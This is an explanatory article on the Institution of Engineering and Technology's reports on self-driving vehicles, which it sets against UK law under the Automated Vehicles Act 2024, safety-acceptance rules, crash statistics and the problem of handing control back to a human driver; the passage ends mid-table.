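# The Institution of Engineering and Technology on the safety of connected and automated vehicles

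## The IET, its publications and UK law on self-driving vehicles

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) is a charity and professional body for engineers and technicians, headquartered in the United Kingdom. In 2021 it had over 158,000 members in 150 countries. It runs events, supports its members' careers and advises government on policy. Since 2014 it has published four main documents on connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). These are road vehicles that exchange data with other systems, do some or all of the driving themselves, or both.

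Parliament makes the law on vehicles, the Department for Transport works out the detailed rules, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, a government body, approves vehicles for sale. The IET does not regulate vehicles, but it can publish, bring people together and answer consultations. Its documents include the views of several kinds of speaker, and a recommendation from a panel of members is better evidence of the institution's view than a remark by a guest at one of its dinners.

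### How the IET arrives at a position

In August 2014, the IET's trustees proposed to respond to a government consultation on testing driverless cars and asked members for help. The government had promised in its 2013 Autumn Statement to review the law on such testing, and the Department for Transport was asking the public 20 questions, including whether a test car should carry a second person as an observer and whether trials needed a special legal regime. Lloyd (2014), in *Review of the legislative and regulatory framework for testing driverless cars*, passed the request on to a mailing list for system-safety specialists on 27 August, with a deadline of 1 September. Lloyd, a fellow of the IET, had received the request only on 26 August and was openly disappointed by the short notice.

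The trustees wanted comments only from members with expertise who had studied the consultation papers, and each contributor had to state their relevant experience. The IET would treat the replies as confidential, combine them into "a corporate view" and name nobody. It would answer only the questions within its competence. Confidentiality lets an engineer who works for a car maker speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many members took part, who employed them or whether they disagreed. The notice shows that the IET planned to respond, but doesn't show whether it did. In a much later call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport asked organisations to explain how they had assembled their members' views.

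The IET was more open about who wrote its 2021 report, *Advancing safety in transport through automation*, which lists eight authors and their affiliations. Seven were members of the IET's transport panels and one was an academic at the University of Derby. They wrote on behalf of the IET and presented the text as the view of its Transport Policy and Sector Panels. They described the report as a starting point for debate and "not a definitive solution". The IET describes itself as independent and impartial, but the authors included people with a stake in the field, from the engineering consultancies WSP and BMT and from Volocopter, a developer of air taxis.

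### The four documents

Paula-Marie Brown, then the IET's head of transport, wrote the earliest of the four, *Autonomous Vehicles*. It describes a dinner debate that the IET held in 2014 for over 50 guests from universities, industry, research organisations and policymaking. Phil Blythe, professor of intelligent transport systems at the University of Newcastle, gave the keynote. The hosts then asked the guests who would benefit from automated vehicles, what the unintended consequences might be and what to expect in 5, 10 and 15 years. The paper summarises their answers.

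The 2014 review has no list of recommendations. The guests agreed that somebody should act as "system architect" and set common rules across manufacturers and countries, but they did not settle whether that should be a regulator, the government, the Highways Agency or a joint venture of car makers. They also suggested that engineers talk about "assisted" driving, because the public might find "autonomous" frightening. Brown speaks for the institution in a few places, most strikingly in writing that it is "our responsibility to see these technologies brought to market". The guests also thought the IET should champion automated vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality. The review reads partly as minutes and partly as advocacy.

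The second document is the IET/KTN's *Automotive Cyber Security*, a joint review with the Knowledge Transfer Network, a body that helps British companies innovate. It has no named author and no date, though its references run to January 2015. Its material comes partly from an event in November 2014, which more than 50 engineers and technical specialists attended, and partly from the project managers and outside sources. The IET/KTN ruled out prescribing remedies from the start. The review does end with six recommendations, but they are recommendations for further debate:

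- talks between car industry bodies and professional bodies in other sectors that already work on cyber security
- a working party to explore, among other things, a code of practice for increasingly autonomous vehicles
- an IET report on how cyber security affects the skills that engineers in the sector need
- a briefing on the changing relationship between driver and vehicle
- a briefing on who is liable after a cyber attack
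- a series of events on problems common to all forms of transport

None of these sets a technical requirement for a car, and the two organisations expected industry to take the lead on most of them.

For *Expect the Unexpected* (2017), the IET instead held a workshop where experts from transport, local government, academia, telecoms and technology played out five journeys on maps of a real British city's roads: a trip from the countryside into town, a commute from a workplace in the town centre, a hospital visit from the suburbs, a parcel delivery in the centre and a town-centre trip by an older traveller. The organisers sorted the problems into themes, then took comments from the IET's Transport Sector Steering Group and from people in government, research and industry. The report again has no named author, but this time the IET does make recommendations, each addressing an unintended consequence.

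| Unintended consequence | What the IET recommended |
|---|---|
| Public mistrust costs the UK the benefits of CAVs | Give the public a more nuanced understanding of CAVs |
| Rival companies develop technologies that do not work together | Make all parties collaborate on new rules and standards |
| Uncertainty stops councils investing in infrastructure | Plan new infrastructure around changes in how communities live and work |
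| Local transport changes fast and unpredictably | Encourage new ways of working in companies and public bodies |

The recommendation on standards is the most specific of the four, since the workshop named six areas that needed a response. They ranged from rules for roads that automated and ordinary vehicles share to security standards for control systems, which the IET said did not yet exist. The other three recommendations are so broad that it would be difficult to tell whether anyone had carried them out. The report also contains long signed comments from individuals at Bosch, the research company TRL, York council and Milton Keynes council, which are personal opinions rather than findings of the workshop. Nick Reed of Bosch, for example, wrote that anxiety "quickly disappears" once people get used to CAVs, which was his own reading of the public trials.

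The 2021 report covers rail, sea and air as well as road, and its six recommendations are the firmest the IET has made on the subject. In two of them, the panels called on the Department for Transport to publish risk comparisons across the four modes in its annual statistics and to set up a branch to investigate road crashes. They also called for investment in ways to check the data behind artificial intelligence systems, a new functional-safety standard common to all four modes, a review of cyber security standards, and more research on public perception.

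### Levels of automation and the 2021 forecast

Most discussion of automated driving uses a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The IET's workshop report includes a version of it. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 a computer gives some assistance, and at Level 2 it carries out driving tasks while the driver watches at all times. Level 3 is awkward because the computer drives and monitors the road, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the vehicle needs no driver for a defined task, such as driving in a city or running a shuttle, and at Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

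The same report forecast that cars capable of "fully automated urban driving" would arrive "as soon as 2021 or even earlier". This capability is Level 4 on the IET's version of the scale. The IET cited no source for the date. It called the move to fully connected and automated vehicles "inevitable" and expected fully automated vehicles to become the norm in the 2030s.

Britain missed the 2021 date by a wide margin. According to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), Uber and the British company Wayve launched the first automated cabs that Londoners could hail in September 2026, and each had a driver ready to intervene. The forecast looks more accurate abroad. The news agency reported that self-driving taxis were already available in many American cities, and Waymo, the largest operator there, began public driverless rides in Las Vegas that same month.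 The dinner guests of 2014 had been more cautious. They expected automated road vehicles to remain in closed systems, such as pods on their own tracks, for about five years, and thought those systems might start to merge with ordinary roads after ten. Their forecast has proved more accurate, though it was vague enough to be hard to get wrong.

### The law from 2018 to 2026

Parliament first addressed insurance for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The Act left open how to decide whether a vehicle was fit to drive itself. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, examined that question in a four-year review. They consulted three times between 2018 and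 2021 and recommended a new Act in their final report of January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

Under the new framework, as the Department for Transport describes it, a vehicle must get through two processes. In type approval, the Vehicle Certification Agency checks the vehicle against technical, safety and environmental standards. In authorisation, the agency applies the self-driving test. The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle with a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

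The test does not mention SAE levels, but a Level 2 car could not pass it, because such a car depends on a driver who watches constantly. The assessment depends on place and circumstances, so a car could in principle pass on motorways and fail in towns. Ministers applying the test must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, which sets the standard of safety they expect.

When a vehicle is authorised, a company called the authorised self-driving entity becomes legally answerable for how the vehicle drives itself. Some self-driving features need a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is not responsible for how it drives itself but may have to take over after a warning called a transition demand. Other features don't need anyone on board who can drive, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Once vehicles are on the road, a regulator can fine companies or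 suspend or withdraw authorisations, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame.

Much of this had yet to be put into practice in late 2026. A call for evidence on the Statement of Safety Principles closed in September 2025, and another on most of the remaining rules ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. The government then consulted on a draft of the Statement. ITS UK, an association for the intelligent transport industry, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in September. The Statement, the central document of the authorisation scheme, was therefore still not final that month.

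Part 5 of the Act came into force on 15 May 2026, together with regulations for a permit scheme that allows driverless passenger trials before the rest of the framework is ready. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported on 4 September that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Transport for London had instead licensed Uber and Wayve's cars under the older rules for private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel and stays legally responsible throughout the journey. Waymo had planned a commercial London service for September but had no permit by the middle of the month, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*.

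The obstacles seem to be partly political. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blamed technical problems, infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle in City Hall. Local consent was still under discussion in October, when the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) included a chapter on the criteria for agreeing to driverless services, such as road danger, congestion and accessibility.

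### Who answered the consultations

The Law Commission published an index of the responses to each of its three consultations. *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19* has 178 entries, *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 2* has 109 and *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3* has 117. The IET does not appear under its own name in any of them. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, ITS UK and the Institute of Highway Engineers, which are comparable bodies, responded to all three consultations. Two of the Institute of Highway Engineers' responses were joint ones with a software company.

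The IET might have contributed to responses from two collective bodies on the lists. The UK Computing Research Committee answered the second consultation, and the National Engineering Policy Centre, through which engineering organisations address government jointly, answered the third. The lists give only respondents' names, so it is unclear whether the IET did contribute, or whether individual members replied through their employers.

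The indexes also cover only the Law Commissions' review, so they do not show whether the IET sent written evidence to the House of Lords inquiry of 2016–17 or the House of Commons Transport Committee's inquiry of 2022–23, or whether it answered the government's consultations of 2025 and 2026. This matters because parts of the 2024 Act, such as the provision for crash investigators, resemble things the IET had asked for. The resemblance is not evidence of influence, because aviation, rail and shipping already had such investigators and anyone looking at those industries could have had the same idea.

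The IET had one personal connection to Parliament through the Earl of Selborne, who chaired the Lords inquiry. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2016) records that he declared an honorary fellowship of the IET at the first session, on 1 November 2016. He also gave the keynote address at the workshop behind the IET's 2017 report. Neither fact shows that the committee took any of its conclusions from the IET.

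## How safe is safe enough, and how it can be shown

In the IET's 2021 report, its transport panels set the aim that automated road, rail, sea and air systems should be at least as safe as the transport people already use, and much safer in the longer term. The panels thought trains, ships and aircraft could meet this aim from the day they entered service. They were less sure about road vehicles, because roads are more complex and engineers may be unable to simulate or test every scenario in all conditions.

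Those two claims fit together if the aim is a target, because road vehicles can miss a target for a few years and then catch up. But in explaining a rule from the railways, the panels also wrote that new technology "must offer at least the same safety as that which it replaces", and highlighted the sentence. That sounds like a condition of entry, and a car that fails one should stay off the road. None of the six recommendations deals with a car that falls short.

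The reasoning also supports a weaker conclusion than the panels wanted. If engineers cannot test every scenario, they cannot fully prove that a car is as safe as a human driver, but that doesn't mean the car is less safe. Learner drivers don't meet every scenario before they get a licence either. The two claims are easiest to reconcile if the second is about proof, since an automated car might be as safe as human drivers well before anyone can demonstrate it. The practical question is then how much proof to demand before the car carries passengers.

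### Rules for acceptable risk

The panels defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, a definition they took from European standards. They surveyed several rules that engineers use to decide what risk is acceptable, but did not recommend one for roads.

Under the first, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it unless they can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The IET report includes the government's value for that benefit, £1,554,395 for each death prevented, in figures from 2019. If a better sensor would prevent ten deaths over the life of a fleet, the benefit is about £15.5 million, and the company would have to fit the sensor even if it cost somewhat more than that. The rule doesn't compare cars with human drivers, so a car could be safer than any human and still fail because its maker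 left out a cheap improvement.

The railway rule, known as GAMAB from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new guided transport system to carry no more risk than an equivalent existing one. Several countries have made this law, and the panels' own aim for automated vehicles is close to it. One weakness is that a car could be more dangerous for cyclists and still pass overall by being safer for its passengers. Another is that the benchmark changes over time. The panels noted in 2021 that the UK no longer set road safety targets, but in January 2026 the government adopted a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. A car that matches the drivers of 2021 could fall well short of the benchmark by then.

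Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. In Germany this is children aged 5 to 15, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. No single technical system may add more than a twentieth of that:

2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 1 × 10⁻⁵

This is one death a year for every 100,000 people. Britain's existing roads would fail this test, since the panels counted 1,784 road deaths in Great Britain in 2018. In a population of about 64.5 million, that is a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the limit. If self-driving vehicles replaced all human drivers and killed people at the same rate, they would pass GAMAB but fail MEM. To pass both, they would have to cut deaths to about 645 a year.

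The comparison is rough, because the German limit applies to an individual's risk and the British figure is an average that includes people who seldom travel. The result also depends on how much driving the new vehicles do. If they had the same death rate as human drivers and made up a third of traffic, they would cause about 0.9 deaths per 100,000 people and meet the limit. If they made up two thirds, they would exceed it, although each car would be no more dangerous. A regulator therefore has to choose a rule before assessing whether a car meets it.

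### Faults, working sensors and learned behaviour

Carmakers have mostly used functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, to show that their vehicles are safe. The general standard, IEC 61508, ranks hazards by likelihood and consequence and defines four levels of dependability. Individual industries adapt it, and the version for cars is ISO 26262. Engineers using ISO 26262 work out what would happen if a component malfunctioned, rate the hazard, and follow stricter development rules for higher ratings.

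ISO 26262 applies to faults, such as a camera that stops sending images. A hazard can also arise when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when low sun hides a cyclist from a working camera. Engineers call protection against this second kind of hazard safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). They describe the scenes a car may meet, decide what it should do in each, and set criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is low enough. They also consider how drivers might foreseeably misuse the system.

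SOTIF was still a provisional specification, ISO/PAS 21448, when the IET panels wrote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022.

The panels did not expect SOTIF to solve the hardest problem, which they called an "enormous semantic gap". An engineer can specify how quickly a conventional brake controller must respond and then test whether it does, but nobody can write a complete description of a pedestrian. Developers instead train software on many examples, and its behaviour depends on what those examples contain. They can measure how often the software recognises pedestrians in a test set, but there is no accepted way to convert that score into a rate of road deaths. It is also unclear when to correct an error found in the training data and how the correction affects the safety case. The panels thought aviation had made the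 most progress, through its software standard DO-178C, but even there engineers could not completely specify how such systems behave.

Two of the panels' recommendations address this gap. The one on checking AI data includes a national infrastructure for sharing data across all forms of transport. The other, the common functional-safety standard, would cover maintenance as well as design. The panels also wanted a "fundamental rethink" of IEC 61508, then in its 2010 edition.

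The data infrastructure is the most useful of these ideas. Shared data would let a regulator test different companies' software on the same difficult scenes, although recordings from one car's sensors may not suit another's, and data from ships will not help a car recognise a cyclist. The case for a common standard is weaker, because most sectors already shared IEC 61508 and each adapted it to its own needs. They might well do the same with a successor. The panels themselves pointed out that a trained operator can often rescue a train, ship or aircraft when automation degrades, but that this is unlikely to work on roads.

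Standards bodies have since published two documents that address the problem the panels described, but neither is the binding cross-transport standard the panels wanted. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It is not specific to any industry and gives guidance rather than requirements. In the same year, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that also covers data sets.

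Regulators are relying more on safety cases, in which a company sets out its safety claims and the arguments and evidence for each. The University of York argues for this approach over "some arbitrary statistic", and treats statistics as one kind of evidence among several. A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving would require a safety case, a safety management system and reports on vehicles in service. In June 2026 the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

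### What a mileage test would take

Another approach is to ignore how the software works and count deaths. A list in the IET report, credited to Wikipedia, gives 230 miles as the distance by car that raises a traveller's risk of death by one in a million, or one micromort. That is equivalent to one death per 230 million miles, which indicates how long counting would take.

If a self-driving fleet has exactly that death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*n*/230 million). This chance falls to 5% at about 690 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. If one person dies along the way, the required distance rises to about 1.09 billion miles.

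This is an illustration, and the IET has not proposed it as a test. The calculation assumes that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, that the fleet drives on roads as difficult as those human drivers use, and that the software never changes. The last assumption is unrealistic because companies update their software often, and under a strict statistical approach the count would restart with each update. The micromort figure also covers only the traveller's risk, so it leaves out pedestrians the car kills.

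The test would fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering 690 million miles without a death, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

No company is close to that distance. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, about 39% of the total. Even a perfect record would not have settled the question through deaths alone. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common, so they give an answer sooner. Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers in the same cities:

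| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports that American regulators require and adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police, but doesn't do so for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

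In a smaller, independent check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall but a higher rate than humans in Austin, which shows that an average over several cities can hide a bad result in one. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results can both be right, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

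Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in the places where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence about Britain. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Results for one company's software also do not carry over to another's.

British ministers have also cited the claim that a self-driving vehicle will make one error for every 10,000 by human drivers, which the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) credits to the IET. The department wrote that the claim was supported by the fact that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020, but that percentage doesn't measure how often a machine would err. A garbled version of the claim appears without evidence in Brown's 2014 review, in the account of what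 dinner guests expected in 15 years' time.

### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different benchmark from the IET's. Ministers must write the Statement of Safety Principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The draft Statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum at the safety level of careful and competent drivers.

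That is a higher standard than the IET's initial aim. Present-day road safety reflects everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, whereas the legal benchmark excludes them. The Act also allows no grace period, since a vehicle must pass the self-driving test before it is authorised. Nobody knows how much higher the legal standard is, because nobody has measured the death rate of careful and competent drivers as a group.

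The Law Commissions had considered two other benchmarks: the average driver and a driver who is never at fault for an accident. Respondents all wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, and the Commissions concluded that the choice was political and ministers should make it. When the government proposed the present benchmark in 2022, Department for Transport officials judged 56% of responses to be in favour and 39% against, and none of the opponents thought it too strict.

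The draft turns the benchmark into ten principles about behaviour. Several describe ordinary good driving: obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and being predictable. Others cover effects on different road users, including pedestrians and the emergency services. A vehicle must also stay within its design limits and suit the territory where it operates, so a company comparing its cars with human drivers needs data representative of sober, attentive drivers in Great Britain.

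There is no numerical target. The Department for Transport argued that British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and the mileage calculation supports this. The Department also said that crash rates vary between types of road, that some police forces have had problems with their data, and that casualty figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

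Judging a vehicle by its behaviour avoids the wait for data but does not close the semantic gap. The department holds that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is a fair inference for a person, because someone who handles a busy junction well can probably cope with an unusual one. Trained software, however, may handle a thousand junctions and then fail at one that looks slightly different. The department accepted in 2024 that the government cannot test every scenario, so it chose to hold companies accountable for what their vehicles do in the untested ones. This gives companies a strong reason to be careful, but they are held to account only after something has gone wrong.

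The benchmark is also vague. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who researched public attitudes for the department, reported that earlier consultation and research had found no clear definition of it. The Dutch vehicle authority's plans for assessing automated lane-keeping are more specific, defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

### Parity or something better

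The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT) rejected parity in its response to the draft. It wants self-driving vehicles to show a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries, even if this means demanding more than international rules do. That is close to the IET's long-term aim, but CIHT wants it from the start.

CIHT also objects to judging vehicles one at a time. If self-driving cars make travel easier, people may travel more. If they replaced all other cars and had 20% fewer deaths per mile, but total mileage rose by 30%, deaths would rise by 4%. The Act's second requirement, safer roads overall, should cover this. But the draft principles mostly concern the individual vehicle, and CIHT asked for another principle on extra traffic.

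ITS UK took the other side in its *Call for Evidence* response of September 2025, calling parity a more realistic target for manufacturers and warning that anything higher would cost more, take longer and be difficult to define. Its members include companies that sell transport technology, so they have an interest in early deployment. Even so, the association asked for a measured profile of each vehicle's risks compared with those of human drivers, which is more than the draft requires. Another trade association, techUK, thinks comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until self-driving vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones.

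In its evidence to MPs before the Act, the RAC Foundation (2022), a transport research organisation, focused on how to show that a vehicle is safe and took no position on parity. It argued that approval should include something like a driving test, and that simulation could cover far more than a human test does, since a learner who takes the test in summer will not meet snow. Regulators would then need a way to check that simulated results hold on real roads. The Foundation gave the example of a junction with poor visibility, where a human driver edges forward and uses judgement. The IET panels had made a similar point about the hand signals, flashed headlights and other unwritten rules that drivers use to negotiate with each other.

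The most valuable evidence for narrowing these disagreements would be a crash rate for careful and competent British drivers on each type of road. If that rate were half the average, parity would already deliver much of what CIHT wants, but if it were only slightly below average, CIHT's case for a higher bar would be much stronger. ITS UK pointed out that detailed data on human driving come mainly from professional drivers and people with an insurer's black box in the car, and neither group is typical.

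ITS UK's warning about cost and delay also needs evidence. Several respondents in the Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), predict that a higher standard would slow deployment, but the summary contains no estimate of how long the delay would be or how many casualties it would cause. To address the RAC Foundation's question, a regulator could have companies predict near misses and minor crashes from simulation, then compare the predictions with what happens when the same version of the software is used on the road. Testing CIHT's concern would require traffic counts in places with and without self-driving services.

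Even with all of this, ministers would not know how much risk the public should accept while the evidence is being gathered. The consultation on the draft Statement closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Parliament must approve the final Statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

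## Handing control back to a human driver

A car that drives itself for only part of a journey has to return control to someone. *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, prepared for the government-funded Venturer trial, uses the term "handover problem" and links it to vehicles that are highly but not fully automated. While the system drives, the person at the wheel has little to do and turns to something else. Over months, their driving gets worse for lack of practice. When the car meets something it can't handle and gives a warning, the person has to notice it, look up, and work out what the traffic is doing and about to do before steering or braking.

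Sarah Sharples, a professor of human factors at the University of Nottingham, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 22 November 2016 that handovers are difficult partly because people perform best with a moderate workload and worse with too little or too much. A sudden handover can take a driver from too little to too much in seconds.

### What the IET has said

Guests at the IET's 2014 dinner debate treated the handover mainly as a matter of training and assumed that the human would remain the backup. In Brown's account, they expected drivers to lose skills as they got used to automation, but to still need those skills to override the system when something went wrong. They thought driving tests and training would have to change, and asked how anyone could train for such an event.

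In a 2021 report, the IET's transport panels question that assumption, drawing on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate what is easy to automate, so, in the IET's paraphrase, "people are left with the hard things to manage". Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because the person gets less practice and the few remaining interventions matter more.

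Sharples, who told the Lords that the paper concerned industrial process control, described another of its ironies, that designers ask a human to monitor a machine that senses more finely and reacts faster than the human can. This is a strong objection to driver assistance, where the driver must watch constantly. It is weaker against a car that meets Britain's legal self-driving test, because nobody has to monitor it, but the argument about lost skills still applies.

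The panels doubted that a trained operator could take over successfully when automation fails on the road, but they did not say what should happen instead. None of their six recommendations deals with handover.

### Pilots and motorists

The panels cited Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where people could not take over from a failing system. Only Air France 447 is a good example of a handover. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled it. They had more than four minutes before it hit the Atlantic but did not regain control.

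In the 737 MAX crashes, software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The crashes are evidence that a human needs a reliable way to override a machine, which was the 2014 guests' concern. They are weaker evidence of how quickly an inattentive person can resume control, because the pilots were already trying to fly the aircraft.

Motorists are in most ways worse placed than pilots to take back control. Natasha Merat, a professor at the University of Leeds, told the Lords that pilots are highly skilled, regularly tested and have plenty of space around them. British drivers don't have to retake their test unless they are convicted of certain offences. Andy Graham, a transport consultant, told the same session that pilots also get practice, because autopilots hand back control fairly often. He said nobody knew whether a car would do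 so regularly, once in 10 years or once in 100.

In the IET's comparison of the four forms of transport, trains, ships and road vehicles stop after a major failure, while aircraft have to land or ditch. This difference favours the car, because someone must fly an aircraft until it is down, whereas a car that has stopped somewhere safe can stay there until its driver is ready to take over. So although Air France 447 is a good reason not to rely on a motorist in an emergency, it is a much weaker reason to rule out handovers altogether.

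### Drivers in a simulator

Sharples also told the Lords about an experiment that her colleague Gary Burnett had run that summer. On five successive days, participants made a simulated 30-minute motorway commute, switching to fully autonomous driving after two or three minutes. They soon trusted the system. They read emails, moved their seats back to watch films and put on reading glasses. On day four, the drivers had to take over in an emergency with "a small number of seconds" of warning. They panicked a little and grabbed the controls, with no time to take their glasses off.

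Sharples called the study very small and somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told people to imagine that reading emails was acceptable. It cannot establish a safe warning time, but it shows that a quick response may not be a good one, because these drivers had their hands on the wheel before they could see the road properly.

In the RAC Foundation's *Taking back control* (2019), Burnett described a Nottingham study of commuting in a Level 3 car, in which the driver must be ready to take over. He said that drivers trusted the technology and valued the free time, especially for using their smartphones, but that their steering just after a handover "could be poor". He recommended new forms of training.

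Both studies are now old, and drivers who have spent years using assistance systems may behave differently. But the question is still open, and in December 2025 the Department for Transport was asking for evidence on whether drivers can safely resume control after disengaging.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, approved in June 2020, had already set a minimum handover time of 10 seconds for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a motorway lane. The system must give the driver visual and audible warnings during the handover. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop in a "minimal risk manoeuvre". According to the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021), British negotiators secured a requirement for sound and vibration after four seconds, partly so that drivers with hearing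 loss would notice the warning.

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. In 10 seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at that speed and about 313 metres at 70 mph, which the department was also considering.

The department received 186 responses to its questions about the system. When it asked whether 10 seconds was fast enough to obey the rules on responding to police and other enforcement vehicles, 44% said no and 26% said yes. Some critics wanted 12 to 20 seconds so that drivers could assess the road, while others thought 10 seconds was too slow if the police were warning of immediate danger.

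Both criticisms are reasonable, and together they show that a handover can't deal with sudden hazards. A longer warning helps the driver, but the car has to drive safely throughout the warning period, whether it officially lasts 10 seconds or 20. If a lorry ahead sheds its load, the car must deal with the hazard itself. A handover is better suited to problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway or worsening rain.

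The regulation's stopping rule caused a separate dispute because the car could stop in a live traffic lane. The department called this a last resort. It expected drivers to miss a demand to take over only rarely, when they were incapacitated.

### The case for a limited handover

The Law Commissions proposed a compromise in their third consultation. A car could count as self-driving even if it sometimes needed a human to take over, provided that its transition demand switched off any unrelated screens, gave visual, audible and vibrating signals, and left the human enough time to regain awareness of the road. The car also had to be safe enough even if the human responded only to that demand.

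Under that last condition, the person in the driving seat would not have to react to a burst tyre or an ambulance unless the car prompted them to. The Commissions had "grave reservations" about expecting people to react without a prompt, because companies could then blame them for the system's failures. Car makers were less convinced, and the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders gave the example of a small fire in the cabin, which the driving system might not detect but the occupant could hardly ignore.

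The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses, records that 50 of 84 respondents agreed with the proposal and 6 rejected it outright. The consultancy KPMG supported it on practical grounds, arguing that occasional requests for help are sensible because engineers can't program a vehicle to manage every situation. Without such requests, a car that could drive itself only on motorways would be of little use, since every journey eventually leaves the motorway.

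Many supporters had doubts about the details, and 28 respondents were concerned about how much time drivers would need. The Commissions had said only that the minimum should be at least 10 seconds. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thought 10 seconds was too short for anyone who wasn't already watching the road to some extent, and wanted cars that relied on so little time to be classed as driver assistance. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested calculating the time from what the driver was allowed to do, such as eating, texting or watching a film.

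A substantial minority wanted any self-driving car to be able to stop itself in a safe place, or at least outside an active lane. The RAC Foundation suggested that on a motorway the car might drive to the next exit or service area. Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology, went further and said the human should take over only after the car had reached a safe state.

The Commissions had rejected such a requirement because nobody agreed on what counted as a safe stop on a motorway. They preferred to weigh how often a car made demands, how often people missed them and what happened then. In a hypothetical case, if a car makes one demand every 1,000 miles and drivers miss one in 1,000, there is one missed demand every million miles. Graham told the Lords that British motorways have about one death per 600 million miles. For the car to match that rate, no more than one missed demand in 600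 could end in a death, even if the car never caused a death in any other way.

The approach is sound in principle, but it needs three numbers that are hard to obtain before the cars are widely used. The ability to stop safely matters so much because it reduces the harm when a driver misses a demand to take over, however often that happens.

### Who is liable

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts much of the Commissions' scheme and part of what the minority asked for. According to the Department for Transport, ministers must ensure that the transition period gives the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving itself safely and legally during that time, give another alert at the end, and deal safely with the situation if nobody takes over. Anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand to take over, so far as is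 reasonably practicable, and ministers must have particular regard to disabled users.

The Act also settles who answers for the driving at each stage:

| Stage | Who answers for how the vehicle drives |
|---|---|
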